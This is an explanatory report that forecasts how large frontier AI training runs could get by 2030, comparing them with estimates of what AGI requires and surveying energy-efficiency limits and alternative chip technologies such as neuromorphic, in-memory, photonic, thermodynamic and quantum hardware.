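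AI developers' computing use has also grown faster than the total supply because they have taken a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in 2025. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If the three companies' use grew fourfold a year while total capacity grew 2.5-fold, they would go from using a quarter of the capacity to all of it in about three years. After that, their use could grow only as fast as chip production allowed.

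Local opposition can delay individual projects. If completed, the Stratos data centre in Box Elder County, Utah, would draw 9 gigawatts, more electricity than the whole state uses. Kiplinger reports that protests and lawsuits have delayed the start of work, though other very large projects face fewer obstacles. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* listed investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend.

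### The largest run in 2030

Suppose a developer had a site with 5 million H100-equivalents to itself for 90 days. At 16 bits and 40 percent utilisation, the total is

5 × 10^6 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 s ≈ 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP

| Length of run | 16-bit, FLOP | 8-bit, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.6 × 10^28 | 3.1 × 10^28 |
| 270 days | 4.7 × 10^28 | 9.3 × 10^28 |

The largest plausible run at one such site is therefore about 10^29 FLOP, which is 200 times Grok 4's total and half of Epoch's forecast. OpenAI could come close to the forecast 2 × 10^29 FLOP by using both of its Stargate sites for nine months.

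A developer might well choose a smaller run. Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned machines were consistently ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. If that continued, the run would be closer to 10^28 FLOP. But a site on their 2030 trend line could do about 4 × 10^29 FLOP in nine months at 8-bit precision.

The table compares a run of 10^29 FLOP with earlier estimates of what AGI or transformative AI needs. The last column assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year from the date of each estimate until 2030.

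| Estimate | FLOP needed | Algorithms of | Without better algorithms | With yearly tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, adjusted lifetime | 10^28 | 2020 | 10 times enough | 590,000 times enough |
| Cotra, short horizon | 10^31 | 2020 | 100 times too small | 590 times enough |
| Direct Approach, slowdown of 50 | 3 × 10^32 | 2022 | 3,000 times too small | 2 times enough |
| Cotra, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2020 | 300,000 times too small | 5 times too small |
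| Davidson | 10^36 | 2020 | 10 million times too small | 170 times too small |
| Cotra, long horizon | 10^38 | 2020 | a billion times too small | 17,000 times too small |
| Cotra, evolution | 10^41 | 2020 | a trillion times too small | 17 million times too small |

If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year for a decade, it would rise 59,000-fold, far more than the 200-fold increase in raw computation since Grok 4. An error in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress would therefore matter more than an error in the size of the site. If efficiency only doubled each year, it would rise about 1,000-fold over the decade, and the run would fall short of the Direct Approach's estimate by a factor of about 12.

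## New chips, new materials and physical limits

Once developers have all the electricity they can get, they can do more computation only by getting more operations out of each joule. Conventional chips can probably become about 200 times more efficient. Unconventional chips might do better, but the only kind that has been used to train a language model with billions of parameters is the wafer-scale chip, which uses ordinary transistors.

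### Energy per operation

El Capitan draws 29.69 megawatts to sustain 1.809 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 64 bits, Tom's Hardware reports. That is 16 picojoules per FLOP (a picojoule is 10^-12 joules). An H100 draws up to 700 watts and peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, or 0.7 picojoules per FLOP.

Precision accounts for most of the difference. The work of multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so a 64-bit multiplication takes about 16 times as much work as a 16-bit one. Dividing El Capitan's figure by 16 gives 1 picojoule per FLOP. El Capitan's figure also covers a whole machine at its measured speed, while the H100's covers one chip at its peak speed. An H100 that drew 700 watts at 40 percent utilisation would use 1.75 picojoules per FLOP. El Capitan uses about 1.8 on the mixed-precision benchmark, assuming it draws the same power as on the 64-bit benchmark.

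The brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it uses 0.02 picojoules per FLOP, 1/35 as much as an H100. But this ratio depends on the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. The last column shows the cost of electricity, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, for enough H100s to match each estimate at peak speed.

| Brain estimate, FLOP/s | Picojoules per FLOP | Compared with an H100 | Electricity per hour |
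|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 | 3 times less efficient | under 0.1 cents |
| 10^14 | 0.2 | 3.5 times more efficient | 0.7 cents |
| 10^15 | 0.02 | 35 times more efficient | 7 cents |
| 10^17 | 0.0002 | 3,500 times more efficient | $7 |
| 10^21 | 0.00000002 | 35 million times more efficient | $70,000 |

Across Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, electricity would cost less than most skilled workers earn. The chips cost more than the electricity. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the price of an H100 at $30,000 and five years of electricity for it at about $3,000. At those prices, a chip that used no energy would cut the total cost by only 9 percent. Efficiency matters far more at a site with a fixed power supply, where halving the energy per operation doubles the computation the site can do.

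### Landauer's limit and the room left in silicon

Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase a bit, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961, follows from the laws of heat. Before erasure, a bit may be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 either way. The device that stores it has half as many possible states as before, so its entropy has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the device must release heat into its surroundings. At a room temperature T of 300 kelvin, the minimum is

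kT ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10^-21 joules

An H100 uses about 240 million times this minimum energy for one 16-bit operation. Some of the excess is needed for reliability. If a transistor stored a bit with only the minimum energy, random thermal motion would keep flipping the bit. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times more.

An operation also involves many transistors. Even a bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300, of which perhaps 30 switch each time. The H100 has 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs in a clock cycle. If a third of them are used for 16-bit arithmetic, that is still ten times as many as a simple 16-bit multiplier needs, because the chip also needs transistors to control and supply the multipliers.

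Wires use at least as much energy. Every signal has to charge a wire, and the charge needed per unit of length hasn't fallen for over a decade, although transistors have kept shrinking. Moving data farther takes much more energy. A 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules in the arithmetic circuit, while fetching one 16-bit number from main memory takes about 80.

Ho and colleagues estimated how far engineers could reduce these costs in CMOS, the standard technology for silicon chips. In simplified form, their model is

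energy per operation = N × (Q + c × L × V²)

| Quantity | Range for an ideal chip |
|---|---|
| N, transistors switched and wires charged per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Q, energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| c, capacitance of the wire | 20 to 200 picofarads per metre |
| L, average length of wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| V, supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The midpoints of these ranges, on a logarithmic scale, give about 10^-16 joules, split almost evenly between transistors and wires. Ho and colleagues drew random values from the whole ranges and got a typical result of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. Converted to 16-bit precision, that is 0.0034 picojoules per FLOP, about 207 times more efficient than the H100 and six times more efficient than the brain, if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the remaining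 gain over the H100 could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

Conventional chips are unlikely to reach this limit by 2030. On the trend that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, operations per joule at 16 bits double every 1.6 years, so a 207-fold gain would take about 12 years from the H100's launch in 2022, until around 2034. That trend includes the one-off gain from adding matrix units. At the slower rate that Ho and colleagues cite for 32-bit arithmetic, a doubling every 2.7 years, the same gain would take until about 2043. In June 2026 IBM presented a chip that stacks its transistors vertically. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that it is up to 70 percent more efficient than IBM's 2021 design and could reach the market within five years. Improving efficiency 200-fold would take ten successive gains of that size.

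The limit applies to digital chips that represent bits as electric charge, discard that charge after use and keep memory separate from logic. Most alternatives differ in at least one of these ways.

### Memory beside the arithmetic

Neuromorphic chips imitate two features of the brain. Their artificial neurons signal with spikes, so a neuron without input uses almost no energy. The chips also store each connection's strength next to the neuron that uses it, so they don't have to fetch it from main memory.

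Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's neuromorphic chip. Most of its weights take only three values (one positive, one negative and zero), so the chip can replace matrix multiplications with additions. They estimate that Loihi 2 would use about half as much energy per token as models of similar size on a small Nvidia processor for portable devices. They also ran the same model on an H100, serving one user:

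| Task | Loihi 2, millijoules per token | H100, millijoules per token |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 500 tokens | 405 | 10,100 |
| Writing 16,000 tokens | 405 | 9,800 |
| Reading 500 tokens | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| Reading 16,000 tokens | 3.7 | 0.9 |

Loihi 2 has a large advantage in writing because the H100 is serving only one user, which leaves nearly all of the H100's arithmetic units idle. When the H100 can process thousands of tokens together, it uses a quarter of the energy. Training also processes many tokens together, so the last row best indicates how the two chips would compare in training. The Loihi figures are preliminary estimates, because Abreu and colleagues had put only one block of the model on a chip. The model averaged 39.6 percent on six language tests, compared with 51.1 percent for a conventional model with 500 million parameters.

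Intel's largest neuromorphic system, Hala Point, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and room for 128 billion synapses, about a thousandth of the number in a human brain. SpiNNaker 2, from Dresden and Manchester, runs spiking networks on large numbers of small Arm processors. IBM's NorthPole doesn't use spikes, but it also stores weights next to the circuits that compute with them. Each chip has only 224 megabytes of memory, so IBM used 16 of them to run a language model with 3 billion parameters. NorthPole can run models but not train them. According to TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?*, neuromorphic chips are unlikely to replace GPUs (graphics processors, such as the H100) in data centres.

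The American company Cerebras takes the same idea further with conventional transistors. Chip makers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but Cerebras makes one chip from nearly the whole wafer. Its 2024 version has 44 gigabytes of memory spread among 900,000 cores. The rated bandwidth of that memory is about 6,000 times that of an H100's main memory. The chip is 57 times the size of an H100, so it has over 100 times as much bandwidth for the same area of silicon. The extra bandwidth helps most when a language model is writing one token at a time.

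The main obstacle is memory capacity. At four bits per weight, Kimi K2.6 would fill 12 wafers, without counting users' caches. Wafer-scale chips can still train models. In 2023 Cerebras used 16 systems with the previous version of the chip to train a 13-billion-parameter model on about 20 tokens per parameter. That takes 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifteenth of GPT-3's total. The design reduces memory traffic and communication, but the arithmetic itself is about as efficient as on any other silicon chip.

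### Arithmetic inside the memory

An analogue in-memory chip stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell in a grid. The chip applies the input numbers as voltages along the rows. The current through each cell is the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from all the cells in a column add up in a shared wire. The chip therefore multiplies a whole matrix by a list of numbers in one step, without moving any weights. Converters at the edge of the grid turn the currents back into digital numbers.

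Low capacity used to be the main weakness of chips that compute in memory. In *3D-NAND-CIM*, Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2026) bonded a logic chip to the kind of flash memory that stores files in phones, with cells stacked in many layers. Their chip, from IBM and Micron, holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, compared with 66,000 for an earlier design that used phase-change memory. A trillion weights would fit on about 240 chips the size of an H100, instead of 18,000. The prototype holds about 24 million weights in 48 layers. It uses one layer at a time, for 360 nanoseconds each, so in principle it could go through all of them in 17 microseconds. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its memory once.

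The energy saving is much less impressive, at about 30%. The chip performs 4.2 trillion operations per joule, or 0.24 picojoules per operation, while an H100 at 8 bits uses 0.35. The chip's weights are also accurate to only three or four bits. Older designs with phase-change or resistive memory reached about 20 trillion operations per joule, about seven times as many as the H100, but these figures cover only the memory grid and its converters, not a complete computer.

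Errors are small enough for simple tasks. With 11 million weights on the chip, an image classifier scored 95.96 percent on a test with ten categories, compared with 96.39 percent in software. The loss was larger with 100 categories, where the scores were 76.57 percent on the chip and 79.8 percent in software. Studies of how language models would cope with analogue noise have covered only models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, according to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026).

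Much larger speed-ups come from narrower tasks. A Peking University chip that stores and processes data in one memory array modelled brain structures up to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100, according to *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026). This result is little evidence about training a language model.

Training is harder than running a finished model because the weights keep changing. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that small errors and drift in the cells disturb these updates, and describes training across many kinds of model as an open problem. One compromise is to do the large multiplications in analogue form and the updates digitally. But if a digital copy of every weight has to be stored elsewhere, the chip must move data again, which the design was meant to avoid.

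### Computing with light

A photonic processor represents numbers by the strength or phase of light. In a simple design, a modulator dims each beam to multiply its value by a weight, and a detector adds the beams together. Many wavelengths can pass through one channel at once. The multiplication takes very little energy, and most of the energy goes into producing the light and converting numbers between electronic and optical form.

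Lightmatter built the most complete example, a photonic processor described in *Nature* in 2025. It combines six chips with 50 billion transistors and a million photonic components. Dumé (2025) reports in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* that the processor ran standard networks for images, language and Atari games with accuracy close to that of electronic processors. It performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. That is 1.2 picojoules per operation, more than the H100 uses at its peak, and the H100 is 15 times as fast. Lightmatter writes in *A New Kind of Computer* that it now concentrates on optical links between chips.

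Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, model the converters' power as doubling with every extra bit of precision, so going from 4 to 8 bits multiplies it by 16. Attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each token to earlier ones, is also a problem for some designs, because it multiplies two matrices that both change with the text. In one common design, a computer must calculate new settings whenever the matrix changes. For a 12 × 12 matrix this can take 1.5 milliseconds, long enough for an H100 to perform more than a trillion operations.

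Zhu and colleagues find in simulation that a design with fast modulators for both matrices could use less energy than Nvidia's B200. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a working processor, built into a standard server rack, that has only nine inputs and three outputs.

Photonic hardware has been used for training, though on a very small scale. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* describes a device that updated its own weights as it learned to classify images of 112 × 112 pixels. It performs 120 billion operations per second, about one eight-thousandth of an H100's peak speed.

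### Computing with noise

Digital chips use energy to suppress thermal noise, and more to generate random numbers when a program needs them. Thermodynamic chips use the noise itself as a source of randomness. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) argues that these chips suit diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise, and other programs that draw random samples.

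Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, designed such a chip at the start-up Extropic, with a co-author from MIT. It is a grid of 70 × 70 random bits, each connected to about 12 neighbours that affect its chance of being on. The chip updates the grid 250 times in each of up to eight stages. With an estimated 2 × 10^-15 joules per update of one bit, an image takes

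8 × 250 × 70 × 70 × 2 × 10^-15 ≈ 2 × 10^-8 joules

Jelinčič and colleagues estimate that this is about 10,000 times less than a GPU needs for images of similar quality. But they had built and measured only the circuit that produces random bits, and the rest of the estimate comes from simulations and physical models. The images are small black-and-white pictures of clothes. For small colour pictures they added a conventional neural network, and the estimated saving fell to about tenfold. Adding more bits to the grid could make the results worse unless each bit also had more connections, which are hard to fit on a chip.

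*Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) describes a larger probabilistic machine for optimisation problems. It runs on FPGAs (chips whose circuits users can reconfigure) and needed 3.6 to 5.1 times less energy than a GPU. The GPU program took 20 picoseconds per bit, but specialised programs for a simpler version of the problem have taken three to five on an older GPU. Better GPU software could therefore remove much of the advantage in some cases.

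*Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (2023) predicts that a thermodynamic chip would become faster than a GPU at another task, sampling from a bell-shaped distribution, when the distribution has about 3,000 dimensions. This prediction also comes from a mathematical model, in which the chip's time grows with the square of the number of dimensions and the GPU's with the cube.

Extropic has since turned to language models. In *Z1T* (2026), the company claims over 100 times better energy efficiency than GPUs when running Transformer-like models that divide the work between its Z1 chip and conventional processors. The claim does not cover training. In July 2026 Extropic signed a letter of intent for up to $75 million in US government funding to take its technology from prototype to production.

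### Cold and reversible circuits

Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance, and their switches use only about 10^-19 joules per operation. But they work at around 4 kelvin, where a practical refrigerator uses several hundred watts or more to remove one watt of heat. Including refrigeration, each operation uses about 10^-16 joules, roughly the same as the most efficient conventional gates today.

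Cooling doesn't get around Landauer's limit either. The limit is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at 300, but even a perfect refrigerator uses enough energy to bring the total back to the room-temperature minimum. Superconducting chips also have few switches and lack dense memory. A processor from Yokohama National University had about 20,000 switches, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors.

Reversible logic avoids the limit because it erases almost no information. In a conventional chip, the energy stored in a wire turns into heat whenever the signal changes. A reversible chip raises and lowers the voltage gradually and recovers most of that energy. The loss is inversely proportional to the time taken, so running ten times more slowly cuts the loss by up to 90 percent. But the same output then requires ten times as many chips. At the prices Ho and colleagues used, this would add $270,000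 in chip costs to save $2,700 of electricity. Reversible logic would save money only if chips became very cheap compared with power. Engineers would also have to redesign circuits to keep their signals precisely synchronized.

### New materials

Researchers also hope to replace silicon with two-dimensional semiconductors, which are sheets a few atoms thick. Their thinness keeps transistors controllable at very small sizes. In 2025 a team at Fudan University built a 32-bit processor from 5,900 transistors made of one such material, molybdenum disulphide. Groups in Wuhan and Hong Kong used the same material for an analogue multiplier. Rambler's *Разработан нейроморфный чип для работы ИИ на гаджетах* reports that their way of encoding signals cut the multiplier's energy use by up to 90 percent compared with ordinary signals on this type of hardware.

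Carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon, can also serve as transistors. In 2019, MIT researchers built a 16-bit processor with about 14,000 nanotube transistors. Lightmatter, which has a competing technology, argues that nanotubes could at most double the efficiency of computation, because wires use half the energy. This assumes the voltage stays the same. The energy needed to charge a wire is proportional to the square of the voltage, so a transistor that worked reliably at half the voltage would cut the energy used by the wires by three quarters.

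Memristors are resistors whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them, so they can store the weights in an analogue chip. A Cambridge team made one from hafnium oxide with added strontium and titanium that switches at about a millionth of the usual current. Such devices could cut AI energy use by 70 percent, according to IO+'s *New brain-like chip could slash AI energy use by 70%* (2026), but that figure is projected from a single kind of device rather than measured on a working AI system. Ferroelectric materials keep an electric polarisation after the power goes off, so they can also store weights. A ferroelectric layer inside a transistor might also let it switch at a lower voltage.

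Turning a good device into a mass-produced chip is a separate problem. Manufacturers need billions of nearly identical devices, which must survive years of heat and fit into a manufacturing process with hundreds of steps. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so if one in a billion failed, the chip would have 80 faulty ones. Hafnium oxide has an advantage because chip factories already use it. Photonics has a similar advantage, since Lightmatter and its rival Lightelligence both used standard manufacturing methods.

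### Why quantum computers don't speed up training in general

A quantum computer can hold a combination of many possible states at once, but a measurement returns only one of them. A quantum computer is faster than an ordinary computer only when an algorithm can make the wrong answers cancel out. Researchers know how to do this for problems such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules, but they have no such method for training neural networks in general. Training would also require the machine to load trillions of tokens of ordinary data and read out billions of weights through repeated measurements.

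Some quantum algorithms give a smaller, quadratic speed-up, turning N steps into about √N. If training could use such an algorithm, a future error-corrected machine performing a million steps a second would be faster than Colossus 2, which performs 10^21, only on problems that would take Colossus 2 more than about 32 years. Quantum simulations might produce useful training data for chemistry, but that wouldn't make training faster.

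### What would show that a new chip can train a large model

The technologies address different bottlenecks. Photonic and thermodynamic chips aim mainly to make computation more efficient, while wafer-scale, neuromorphic and in-memory chips mainly reduce memory traffic. Superconducting circuits, reversible logic and new transistor materials aim to reduce the energy of each switch. A chip that relieves only one bottleneck is soon limited by another. If arithmetic took half of a system's energy, eliminating that energy use would only double the system's efficiency.

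Training places extra demands on analogue memory. Training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, in batches of 4 million, would update every weight 75,000 times, while flash cells typically wear out after 1,000 to 100,000 writes. The flash chip from IBM and Micron also stores each weight at one of 16 levels, which are far too coarse to record the small change from a single update.

Jelinčič and colleagues argue against judging new hardware only by today's models, because researchers designed language models to suit GPUs and might have found other methods with different hardware. It is reasonable to keep looking for such methods, but a new one would still have to match existing models at useful tasks.

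A good and fairly cheap first test of a new chip would be to train a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. This takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can do in three and a half days at 40 percent utilisation. The new chip should reach the same loss as the H100 on the same data, and its developers should count the energy used by memory, converters and cooling. Repeating the test at several larger sizes would show whether errors grow with scale. The decisive result would be a run at GPT-3's scale, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, that used less energy or money than the best GPUs available at the time.
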